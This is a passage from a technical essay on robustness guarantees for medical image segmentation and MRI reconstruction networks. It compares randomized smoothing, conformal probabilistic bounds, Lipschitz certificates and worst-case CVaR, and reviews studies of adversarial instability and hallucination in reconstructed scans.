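Segmenting a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels requires 262,144 labels, and a guarantee about an organ's outline has to hold for all of them at once. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extends smoothing to this task and explains why two simple extensions fail.

One way to apply smoothing is to treat the whole outline as a single label. This requires the same outline to appear in more than half of the noisy copies. Suppose the noise has only a one in 10,000 chance of changing each pixel's label, independently of the others. The chance that a noisy copy keeps all 262,144 labels is then 0.9999<sup>262,144</sup>, or about four in a trillion.

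The other is to certify each pixel separately. Each certificate then has its own chance *α* of being wrong, and these chances add up. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For *N* pixels,

$$\Pr[\text{at least one certificate is wrong}]\ \le\ N\alpha$$

With *α* = 0.1%, the bound is 10% for 100 pixels and 100% for 1,000, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 0.1% for a chest X-ray requires each pixel's certificate to be wrong no more than about four times in a billion. A single unstable pixel can also make it impossible to certify the outline, and most outlines have unstable pixels along the edge, where two doctors might also disagree.

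Fischer and colleagues let the network abstain on unstable pixels. Their program tests whether each pixel's most common label has a probability above a threshold *τ*, such as 75%, and corrects the tests for the number of pixels. Pixels that fail get no label, and the rest share one certified radius. By the smoothing formula, this radius is *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*τ*), or 0.17 when *σ* is 0.25 and *τ* is 75%.

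The correction requires few additional noisy copies for stable pixels. If every copy agrees on a pixel's label, 68 copies are enough to certify it when 262,144 pixels are tested together, compared with 25 when the pixel is tested alone. If only 80% of the copies agree, the correction raises the number needed from about 700 to about 2,500. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, Fischer and colleagues certified the correct label for up to 88% of pixels.

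### Reducing the output to one number

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues avoid the union bound in a different way in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025). They run the unmodified network on random perturbations of an image and reduce each output to a single number. They then apply conformal inference, which Geng and colleagues used to compare the paths of simulated vehicles, to get a probabilistic bound on that number for further perturbations.

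A segmentation network computes scores at every pixel, usually one per class. For a street scene of 720 by 960 pixels and 12 classes, that makes 8,294,400 scores. The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the network on a training sample of random perturbations. For each score *k*, record the average *c<sub>k</sub>* and the largest distance *w<sub>k</sub>* from that average.
2. Run the network on a new calibration sample of *m* perturbations. For each output *y*, find the score that moved furthest relative to its range in step 1:

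$$R=\max_k \frac{|y_k-c_k|}{w_k}$$

3. Sort the *m* values of *R* and choose one near the top as the threshold *R\**.
4. Give each score *k* the range from *c<sub>k</sub>* − *w<sub>k</sub>R\** to *c<sub>k</sub>* + *w<sub>k</sub>R\**.

These ranges form a box, which is a probabilistic reachable set because it contains the network's outputs for most perturbations but not necessarily all. *R* is a maximum over all the scores, so whenever it is at most *R\**, all 8,294,400 scores are within their ranges. The method therefore needs only one statistical statement per image, regardless of the number of pixels.

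### What 8,000 samples guarantee

For most of their networks, Hashemi and colleagues draw 8,000 calibration perturbations and use the second-largest *R* as the threshold. The share of perturbations this threshold covers depends on which 8,000 they draw. With 99.7% confidence over that draw, the box contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of perturbations.

To see where the 99.7% comes from, let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the value that exactly 0.1% of all perturbations exceed. The threshold covers too few perturbations only if it is below *R*<sub>0</sub>. Since it is the second-largest value in the sample, this requires that at most one of the 8,000 perturbations exceed *R*<sub>0</sub>. The chance of none or one is

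$$0.999^{8000}+8000\times 0.001\times 0.999^{7999}\approx 0.0003+0.0027=0.003$$

This calculation doesn't depend on the network or the image size. More samples strengthen both levels. In an example from slides for an earlier version of the method, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, using the third-largest value from 200,000 samples as the threshold covers 99.99% of perturbations with more than 99.9999% confidence.

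| Images | Image size | Parameters | Calibration samples | Coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lungs) | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal blood vessels | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid street scenes | 720 × 960 | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 1,024 × 2,048 | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

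The largest network has the shortest time because Hashemi and colleagues used far fewer samples and only the basic method. They list a confidence of 99.7% for it too, but the same calculation with 921 samples and 99% coverage gives 99.9%.

The 99.7% confidence applies to each image separately. Hashemi and colleagues report averages over 200 test images. If the samples are independent, the chance that all 200 guarantees hold is 0.997<sup>200</sup>, or about 55%. Using 12,000 samples per image instead of 8,000 would be enough to raise this chance to 98%.

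### The clipping block

The basic method gives loose bounds when there are millions of scores. If the training sample in step 1 has 1,000 perturbations, each score has about a one in 1,000 chance of moving further in the next image than it did in any of them. About 8,300 of the 8,294,400 scores will do so. *R* takes its value from the most extreme of these, and the threshold widens every score's range by the same factor, even for scores that hardly moved.

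Hashemi and colleagues tighten the bounds by first building a set from outputs they have already seen:

1. Find the directions in which the training outputs vary most, using principal component analysis, and describe each output by its position along a small number of them.
2. Form the convex hull of these positions, which contains every weighted average of them. For three points on a plane, the hull is the triangle between them.
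3. Pass each new output through a "clipping block", which moves it to the nearest point in the hull if it lies outside.
4. On the calibration sample, measure the difference between each actual output and its clipped version, and use the basic method to put a box around these differences.
5. Enlarge the hull by that box.

The enlarged hull has the same two-level guarantee as before. It is usually smaller than the original box because the differences are much smaller than the outputs.

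### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

The reachable set gives a range for each class's score at each pixel, and the program compares these ranges. Suppose that at one pixel the score for "road" lies between 2.1 and 3.0 and every other score lies below 1.6. "Road" then has the highest score throughout the set. The pixel is robust if "road" was also its label on the unaltered image, and non-robust otherwise. If the top class's range overlaps with another class's range, the pixel is unknown.

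A non-robust pixel is therefore one whose label changes under nearly every perturbation. The term doesn't cover a pixel whose label changes only under a carefully chosen perturbation. The program marks such a pixel unknown if the samples came close to changing its label, and otherwise may mark it robust.

Comparing ranges can also leave a pixel unknown when its label never changes. Suppose the scores for "road" and "pavement" rise and fall together, with "road" always one point higher. If "road" varies from 0 to 3 and "pavement" from −1 to 2, the ranges overlap, so the pixel is marked unknown although its label is always "road". The convex hull preserves the one-point difference, but the program discards it when it reduces the hull to a separate range for each score.

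Hashemi and colleagues tested two kinds of perturbation. One changes the whole image within an L2 or L-infinity ball. The other darkens randomly selected bright pixels, each by its own amount within a set range. In one chest X-ray, for example, it darkens 15,726 pixels, or 6% of the image. For this second kind, the guarantee covers only changes to the selected pixels, so it does not apply if someone darkens other pixels.

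The bounds for one CamVid image were checked against a million further random perturbations. The output left the reachable set about three times in a million, far less often than the one in 1,000 that the guarantee allows. The scores' observed ranges had a total width 53% that of the guaranteed ranges, so the bounds are fairly tight for random perturbations.

### The perturbations that sampling misses

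The 99.9% is a share of perturbations weighted by how often random sampling produces them. Every harmful perturbation could lie in the remaining 0.1% without violating the guarantee, and an attacker could choose one of them.

The darkening test shows how much of the perturbation set the samples can miss. If each of the 15,726 pixels darkens by an independent amount, uniform over the range, the average darkening has a mean of half the maximum and a standard deviation of only 0.23% of the range. It therefore falls between 49% and 51% of the maximum in practically all of the 8,000 samples. If an attacker darkens every selected pixel by the maximum, the average is 217 standard deviations above that mean. Like the 890-fold gap for a linear classifier, this distance grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Anything that darkens all these pixels together has the same effect, even without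 an attacker.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perturbations are uniformly distributed, and they leave the worst-case distribution to future work. They suggest replacing conformal inference with a robust version, which allows the real distribution to differ from the sampled one by up to a chosen amount. But an attacker who always uses the same perturbation has a distribution as far from uniform as possible, so this extension would help with moderate changes in conditions rather than with attacks.

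They accept the limit because two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on the lung, retinal and CamVid networks, on a machine with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. They think a probabilistic guarantee is still worth having when no deterministic one is available. The memory failures are a fair reason not to use exact verification, but smoothing also works on networks of this size and covers every perturbation within its radius.

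The guarantee also doesn't provide statistical assurance about a hospital's scans, because scanners don't produce uniform, independent changes to pixels. This is easier to fix than the problem with attackers. Conformal inference works with any distribution a developer can sample, so a hospital could draw perturbations from a measured model of its scanner's noise. The 99.9% would then apply to the conditions in which the network will be used.

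The method is now part of NNV, which can therefore return either a proof or a probabilistic result. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) used it to check three properties of the object detector TinyYOLO, in 111 to 132 seconds each. Each check used 9,230 calibration samples, enough for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. The tool reports "UNSAT" for all three, the same verdict it gives when it has a proof. The paper states clearly that the probabilistic set may omit the outputs of some inputs, but an engineer who reads only the verdict could mistake it for a worst-case guarantee.

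### How smoothing compares

Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with two smoothing methods on the 65.9-million-parameter Cityscapes network. One is Fischer and colleagues' method. The other, from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), can give an unstable pixel a broader label instead of none. The table lists the share of pixels each method could not certify.

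| L2 radius | Smoothing | Adaptive smoothing | Conformal inference on random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Hashemi and colleagues point out that the guarantees are different, although conformal inference appears to do over 100 times better at the smallest radius and 500 times better at the largest. The size of the image shows how much the difference in guarantees matters. A colour picture of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels contains 6,291,456 numbers. A random perturbation of L2 size 0.82 spreads over all of them, so each typically changes by 0.82/√6,291,456 = 0.0003, or less than a tenth of one brightness level. Almost any network would keep nearly all its labels under such a small change, which also explains why the last column hardly rises when the radius grows almost fivefold.

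An attacker with the same L2 budget can concentrate the perturbation on the pixels and directions that matter most. The smoothing certificates hold against such an attacker, but only for the smoothed network. Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee applies to the unmodified network.

### Lipschitz certificates

A certificate can also cover every perturbation without any sampling. A function is Lipschitz with constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input:

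$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\ \le\ L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is also at most 1.

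At each pixel, let *M* be the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. The cheapest way to flip the label is to lower one score by *M*/2 and raise the other by *M*/2, a change with an L2 size of *M*/√2. The pixel's certified radius is therefore

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

An attacker has one budget *ε* for the whole image, and the squared changes at different pixels add up, so the squares of the flipped pixels' radii can total at most *ε*². The program bounds the damage by sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many of the least stable ones fit within this limit. If each of a million pixels has a radius of 0.01 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker can flip at most 0.1²/0.01² = 100 of them. Certifying each pixel separately would give no guarantee at that budget, because every pixel's radius is below 0.1.

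The calculation needs only one run of the network. Massena and colleagues compared it with Fischer and colleagues' smoothing method on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, using a different network for each method. The last column counts correct pixels that the certificate covers.

| L2 radius | Method | Runs of the network | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
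| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 s | 53.5% |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 62 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 60 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63 s | 84.8% |

Massena and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz certificates are about 600 times as fast as smoothing at similar accuracy, but much of that gap may come from the software. Smoothing took about a minute, and doubling the network runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds. Most of the minute must therefore be spent on something else, probably the statistical test for each pixel. With 60 runs, a label's count can take only 61 values, so the program could look up the test results in a short table. Smoothing would still need at least 60 times as many runs as a Lipschitz certificate.

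The Lipschitz bounds are tight when the budget is small. On pictures of cats and dogs, Massena and colleagues found that accuracy under three attacks was close to the certified accuracy at small budgets, but the gap grew at larger ones. The bound assumes that an attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size, which becomes less realistic as the budget grows. Smoothing applied to the same Lipschitz network needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did.

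The special layers make the network less accurate. When trained purely for accuracy on Cityscapes, the Lipschitz network labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives rare classes equal weight, fell further, from 64.6% to 51.8%. This Lipschitz network was still too fragile to provide useful certificates, so the certificates come from more stable but less accurate networks. The method also cannot be used on networks with standard attention layers, because these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

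### Small objects

Certified pixel accuracy can be high even when a network fails completely on the objects that matter most. Roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene, while people take up few pixels. Massena and colleagues computed how far an attacker might reduce the overlap between the predicted and true regions for the class "person" on Cityscapes.

| L2 budget | Lowest possible overlap for "person" |
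|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.8% |

At a budget of 0.1, the certificates guarantee an accuracy of 81.8% over the whole image but only 3.8% for pedestrians, so they can't rule out that nearly every pedestrian disappears. These figures are bounds, so a real attack might do much less damage, but the guarantee for pedestrians is too low to give them or drivers useful protection.

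The same problem occurs with polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Massena and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network to outline them in endoscope images. The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough to use during an examination. The certificate guarantees that an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels on average, and one with a budget of 0.3 at most 87%. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image changes each value by only 0.06 of a brightness level.

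Results for single images can be much better than the average. In one example, a smaller network missed 1% of the polyp's pixels on the unaltered image and was certified to miss no more than 14% at a budget of 0.25. Such a figure could help a doctor decide which outlines to trust, but calculating it requires the true outline, which nobody knows during an examination. The program can then certify only how much of its own prediction might change.

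### Averaging over the worst tail

A coverage guarantee limits how often the network may fail but not how badly. Suppose two lung segmentation networks have the same coverage, each keeping the outline unchanged for 99.9% of random perturbations. In the remaining 0.1%, one mislabels 50 pixels on average and the other mislabels 50,000, enough to remove much of a lung.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, would distinguish the two networks. It is the average loss over the worst share *ε* of cases. With *ε* = 0.1% and the number of mislabelled pixels as the loss, the CVaR is 50 for one network and 50,000 for the other.

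CVaR still depends on the distribution, which a developer seldom knows exactly. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, therefore takes the largest CVaR over all distributions *P* that share a given mean *μ* and covariance Σ:

$$\sup_{P\,:\,\text{mean }\mu,\ \text{covariance }\Sigma}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\text{loss}\bigr]$$

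The worst-case CVaR can be far higher than the CVaR of a familiar distribution. If the loss is a weighted sum of the inputs and has standard deviation *s*, its worst-case CVaR is *s*√((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) above the average loss. For *ε* = 0.1%, that is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for a normal distribution.

Worst-case CVaR is stricter than coverage because it accounts for the size of rare failures and doesn't rely on one assumed distribution. It is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it averages over the tail, so milder inputs can offset a disastrous one. It also excludes an attacker who uses the same perturbation every time, because the resulting distribution has no spread and so doesn't have the required covariance.

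Kishida tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. She generated inputs from six distributions that all had the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6, and measured the margin by which the score for "6" exceeded the highest score for any other digit. With a normal distribution, the network classified every input correctly, and the average margin in the worst fifth of cases was 4.28. With Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, accuracy was 94.3% and the average margin in the worst fifth was −0.09. The average margin over all cases was still 5.84, so the failures could not be detected from that average alone.

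That network has 64 inputs and 32 hidden units. Kishida's method solves an optimization problem over a square matrix with at least one row for every input and hidden unit. For a 512 by 512 X-ray, the inputs alone would require a matrix of about 69 billion entries, or 550 gigabytes at the usual precision. Estimating CVaR from samples takes much less computation. A hospital that has already run a lung network on 8,000 perturbations could take the 80 that changed the most pixels and report the average number of pixels they changed as the CVaR at 1%. That estimate would apply only to the distribution from which the perturbations were sampled.

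## MRI reconstruction: worst-case error without an attacker

Diagnostic classifiers and segmentation networks take a finished scan as input. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a different network may have reconstructed that scan from incomplete measurements. Its output is an image for a radiologist to read, so a guarantee has to bound the error in that image rather than show that a label stays the same.

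### How a network completes a scan

An MRI scanner doesn't measure pixels. It measures spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine waves of brightness that add up to the picture. Given all the frequencies, a computer can calculate the picture with an inverse Fourier transform. Measuring them all takes a long time, so hospitals accelerate the scan by measuring only some. In symbols,

$$y=Ax+e$$

where *x* is the picture, *A* the measurement process, *e* the noise and *y* the measurements, which are fewer than the pixels. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give the example of a 256 by 256 picture with a quarter of its frequencies measured. That makes 16,384 measurements for 65,536 pixels, so the picture can change in 49,152 independent directions without any effect on the measurements. These invisible changes form the null space of *A*.

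Many pictures therefore fit the same measurements, and a reconstruction method needs assumptions about what scans look like to choose among them. Classical methods use a fixed assumption. Total-variation minimization, for example, picks the picture with the least change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Neural networks learn their assumptions from past scans. The simplest approach fills the missing frequencies with zeros, calculates a poor picture and cleans it up with a network, often a standard design called a U-Net. An unrolled network alternates between cleaning up the picture and pulling it back towards the measurements.

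The worst-case error of a method *R* is the largest change in the picture that a measurement change of size *η* or less can cause:

$$E(\eta)=\max_{\|e\|_2\le\eta}\ \|R(y+e)-R(y)\|_2$$

Dividing the change in the picture by the change in the measurements gives the amplification.

Failing coils, a drifting magnet and patient movement all disturb an MRI scanner's measurements. For this reason, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, consider the worst case worth studying even though nobody normally tampers with the measurements. Such disturbances can affect many measurements together, so tests with independent random noise may miss their effect.

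### Six unstable networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four networks for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a picture from X-rays taken at many angles. They ran three tests:

- A program searched for a tiny change to the picture that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible.
- The researchers added card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" to a scan and checked whether they survived.
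- They gave the networks more measurements than in training.

| Network | Training pictures | Measured | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | 60% | Severe distortion | Kept | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | 33% | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | 15% | Severe artefacts | Partly blurred | No gain |
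| Med 50 | Patients' CT | 50 angles | Clear artefacts | – | Worse |
| Ell 50 | Drawings of ellipses | 50 angles | – | Vanished | Much worse |

A dash means the main article gives no result. The largest perturbation distorted Deep MRI's output so badly that a doctor would reject it. The smallest was invisible and produced an artefact that a doctor could mistake for anatomy, which makes it more dangerous. Classical methods given the same perturbed data stayed accurate.

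Ell 50's failure is the least surprising, since its training data contained only ellipses. But Deep MRI and AUTOMAP weren't trained on the symbols either, and their reconstructions preserved them. Other networks can also lose quality when given more measurements. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, trained an unrolled network on a quarter of the frequencies and got worse images when they gave it half. A developer can train a separate network for each setting, although Antun and colleagues estimate that this could take hundreds of networks.

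### Attacking the classical methods too

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained more than 25 networks and computed a separate worst-case perturbation for each one and for total-variation minimization, the classical method. In every task, they found networks at least as robust as the classical method, without any special defence. On knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, the networks had lower errors than the classical method with and without perturbations.

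Darestani and colleagues attacked four methods on ten fastMRI knee images at fourfold acceleration: a U-Net, an unrolled network called VarNet, a classical method and an untrained network fitted to each scan. Each method was vulnerable to perturbations computed for it, but perturbations computed for the U-Net did little harm to the classical method, and vice versa. This explains much of the disagreement. Antun and colleagues had computed perturbations only for the networks, so their test could not reveal the classical methods' weaknesses.

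Training noise is another difference. When Genzel and colleagues trained an unrolled network without noise, its error rose sharply once the adversarial perturbation reached about 15% of the measurements' size. Adding random noise during training prevented this. They suspect that the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise, but a lack of noise can't explain AUTOMAP's failure, because Antun and colleagues state that its training data contained added noise.

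The two groups also measured different things. Antun and colleagues looked at the pictures, while Genzel and colleagues mainly compared L2 errors over whole pictures, which hardly register a small detail. Suppose a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, brighter than its surroundings by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, vanishes from a 320 by 320 picture. The root-mean-square error is

$$0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{100}{102{,}400}}\approx 0.009$$

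or less than 1% of the brightness range. Two methods with the same L2 error can therefore make very different mistakes. Under large perturbations, Genzel and colleagues' classical method blurred the knee scans, while the networks' pictures stayed sharp but showed tiny false vessels in the fat around the joint. A radiologist can see that a picture is blurred, but may not recognise a sharp false vessel as an error.

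In a similar experiment on drawings of ellipses, the networks' reconstructions contained false ellipses. When Genzel and colleagues gave the same measurements to the classical method, its reconstruction contained them too, because the perturbation had put those shapes into the data.

Neither study proves that networks are as stable as classical methods. An attack establishes only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the four methods because their search may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others. For classical methods, there are proofs that the error is at most a constant times the noise, but they require the image to be sparse, meaning that a few numbers describe it almost completely. Real scans meet this condition only approximately.

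The question was still open in 2026. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) computed perturbations meant to add a short white line to fastMRI scans. On brain scans, these changed the unprocessed pictures by about 1% on average, but the U-Net's reconstructions by 76% and VarNet's by 10%. A short line can't account for a 76% change, so the attack must have disrupted much of the picture in at least some scans. Because the perturbations were found by a deliberate search, they are no evidence for the paper's conclusion that noise alone could easily cause such errors. Buğday and colleagues also didn't attack a classical method for comparison.

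### Why accuracy can require instability

Gottschling and colleagues prove that any method that accurately reconstructs two different images with nearly the same measurements must be somewhat unstable. Suppose a healthy scan and a scan with a tumour differ by 1 in L2 distance, while their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both correctly must change its output by 1 when its input changes by 0.01, so its worst-case amplification is at least 1/0.01 = 100.

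Small errors in the two reconstructions barely weaken the result. If the method gets each picture *x* and *x′* right to within *a*, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{amplification}\ \ge\ \frac{\|x-x'\|-2a}{\|Ax-Ax'\|}$$

With *a* = 0.1, the amplification is still at least 0.8/0.01 = 80.

Conversely, a method with an amplification of at most 10 can change its output by at most 0.1 between the two scans. Its errors on them must then add up to at least 0.9, so at least one is 0.45 or more. The method therefore can't both show the tumour clearly when it is there and leave it out when it isn't.

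Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with a tumour of L2 size 0.4 that changed the measurements by only 0.0056, a ratio of about 72. They trained a network to reconstruct the scan correctly with and without the tumour. Small perturbations then made the tumour appear in the healthy scan and disappear from the scan that contained it. The classical method was stable, but it didn't show the tumour when it was present.

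The harm from high amplification depends on the size of the noise. In the example with an amplification of 100, noise of 0.0001 changes the picture by at most 0.01, which is harmless. But if noise can shift either set of measurements by 0.005, the two scans can produce identical data, and no method can then tell the scans apart.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that harmful perturbations aren't isolated points, so random noise has some chance of producing one. When they added random noise to Deep MRI's input, the reconstruction showed a false dark area, even in a trial where they drew the noise only once. The proof doesn't establish that such errors are common, and Genzel and colleagues' networks withstood random noise well.

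### Details that the measurements leave open

A hallucination in a reconstruction is a realistic error that adds a detail the patient doesn't have or leaves out one the patient does have. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) bounds the size of hallucinations using the feasible set, which contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurements, allowing for noise.

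If two pictures in this set are a distance *D* apart, any single reconstruction is at least *D*/2 from one of them. Either could be the true picture, so no method can guarantee an error below *D*/2. A reconstruction that is itself realistic and fits the measurements also belongs to the feasible set, so its error can't exceed the largest distance between any two pictures in the set.

The upper limit would be a useful guarantee, but calculating it requires knowing every realistic scan. A finite collection can only underestimate the largest distance. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices at eightfold acceleration and found no two with measurements close enough to confuse. They therefore made such pairs themselves:

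1. Choose a detail in one scan, such as a cyst.
2. Remove the part of the detail that the measurements would register.
3. Blend the rest into another scan.
4. Check whether the result still looks realistic.

A cyst near the centre of the brain still looked realistic after step 2. When the researchers gave a U-Net the measurements of the scan with the cyst, the reconstruction didn't show the cyst. A larger mass changed considerably in step 2, so its original form does affect the measurements. A method that fits the measurements could not have produced that mass from the healthy scan's data.

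Iagaru and colleagues judged realism by eye and simulated a scanner with one receiver coil. Real scanners use several coils, which provide more information. Darestani and colleagues also note that hospitals often use only twofold acceleration. With more coils and less acceleration, fewer details would be ambiguous.

A stable network can still make this kind of error, just as a stable classifier can still give a wrong answer. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method whose output varies too little within the noise level must hallucinate some details. Training with random noise, which made Genzel and colleagues' networks more stable, therefore doesn't protect against hallucinations.

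Every network entered in a fastMRI competition missed a torn meniscus in one knee, an injury that may need surgery. Classical methods aren't a safe alternative, though. Darestani and colleagues found that on 22 images with known abnormalities, VarNet reproduced the abnormal regions most accurately and the classical method least accurately.

Hallucinations also occur outside the laboratory. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product. The study rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of accelerated sequences but found new artefacts in 84.8%. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, which doctors ruled out only by checking other images from the same examinations. Most of the new artefacts may have been harmless, but a good or fair rating did not mean that a sequence was free of them.

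Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can produce several reconstructions from one set of measurements. Developers often treat differences between these as a sign of uncertainty. But if the model never generates the cyst, every picture will lack it, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Checking that a picture fits the measurements is not enough either, because false details can fit them too. *HalluGen* (2025) uses a diffusion model to create such details as test cases for evaluating image restoration.

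### What the proofs bound

Several recent proofs bound how much a reconstruction can change. *A remark on an error analysis for classical and learned Tikhonov regularization* (2026) proves that one family of methods has a finite Lipschitz constant *κ*, so the amplification is at most *κ*. The proof does not show that *κ* is small. If the method can distinguish the two scans in the earlier example, *κ* is at least 100.

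Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, built a denoising network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and used it in a method that repeatedly improves a picture. Each step brings any two candidate pictures closer together by at least a fixed factor *q* < 1, so the method settles on the same answer wherever it starts. Suppose that a measurement change *δ* alters one step by at most *c*‖*δ*‖. The change in the final picture then satisfies

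$$\|\Delta x\|\le q\,\|\Delta x\|+c\,\|\delta\|\quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\Delta x\|\le\frac{c\,\|\delta\|}{1-q}$$

With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.99, the amplification is at most 100. Sinha and colleagues tested their method on blurred and low-resolution photographs, not on MRI.

Liang and colleagues use randomized smoothing at each denoising step of an unrolled network, adding noise before the step and averaging its results. They found that adding noise to the measurements and averaging the final pictures was ineffective. Their robustness analysis assumes a limit on the size of the denoiser's output, but such a limit can give a very weak guarantee. If a network's output always lies within *M* of some fixed picture, averaging over noise with standard deviation *σ* ensures only that a change in the input is amplified by at most about 0.8*M*/*σ*. Every 320 by 320 picture with values between 0 and 1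 lies within 160 of a uniformly grey one, so with *σ* = 0.1 the limit is about 1,280. The experiments, in which the method resisted attacks better than several alternatives, are better evidence of robustness than a bound that large would be.

*Don't Guess Pixels. Learn Relations! Complex Operators for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) bounds the error itself rather than the change. A network predicts the differences between pixels, and a program finds the picture that best fits both the predictions and the measurements. The bound is the sum of the measurement noise and the prediction errors, divided by a number that reflects how well the measurements and predictions together determine the picture. Nobody knows the prediction errors for a new patient, so a hospital can't calculate the bound. The bound also covers only the exact solution, but the program stops after a limited number of steps.

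Statistical guarantees weaken the claim in a different way. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) bounds the average error under the worst distribution within a set distance of the expected one, so the bound can hold even when errors are large for a few patients. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos and Muthukumar, 2026) uses conformal inference to give each pixel a range of likely values. The ranges were wider around abnormalities and artefacts, which could help a radiologist see where to be careful. But as with small objects in segmentation, a guarantee for 90% of pixels can hold even when every pixel of a lesion falls outside its range.

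### From pixel error to diagnosis

None of these guarantees concerns a diagnostic feature directly, but a small enough bound on the whole picture's error could still protect one. The lesion has an L2 size of 0.3 × √100 = 3, so a proof that the error is below 3 would rule out its complete disappearance. If noise is amplified 100 times and there is no error without noise, the noise would have to stay below 0.03. If the pixels' typical brightness is 0.3, the whole picture has an L2 size of 96, so this noise limit is only about 0.03% of the signal.

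The pasting test comes closer to what a radiologist needs to know. A radiologist who sees no cyst could paste one into the reconstruction and check whether the result is still realistic and fits the measurements. If so, the scan can't rule out that cyst. If not, this is evidence that the measurements would have revealed that cyst, but not that they would have revealed one with a different shape or location.

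When a classifier takes the reconstruction as input, both the reconstruction method and the classifier need a guarantee. Genzel and colleagues attacked such a chain using handwritten digits. The reconstructed images still clearly showed a 9, but the classifier mislabeled them, even when the reconstruction came from the classical method. If the reconstruction amplifies measurement changes by at most *κ* and the classifier has a certified radius *r*, measurement changes smaller than *r*/*κ* can't change the diagnosis. With the radius of 0.58 from the mole example and *κ* = 100, this limit is 0.0058.

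Iagaru and colleagues' lower bound depends on the measurements and not on the reconstruction method, so lowering it requires more data or a better choice of measurements, and a better network can't help. The choice of measurements can matter as much as the amount. Genzel and colleagues found that both networks and total-variation minimization were less robust when the scanner measured 23% of the frequencies along parallel lines than when it measured 17% along lines through the centre. Giannakopoulos and Muthukumar suggest that future scanners could use uncertainty maps to decide how long to scan each patient. This would help with errors that the maps reveal, but if a network leaves out a cyst and the map shows low uncertainty there, the scan might end too early to find it.

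## The 2026 verification competition: how far proofs reach and how they go wrong

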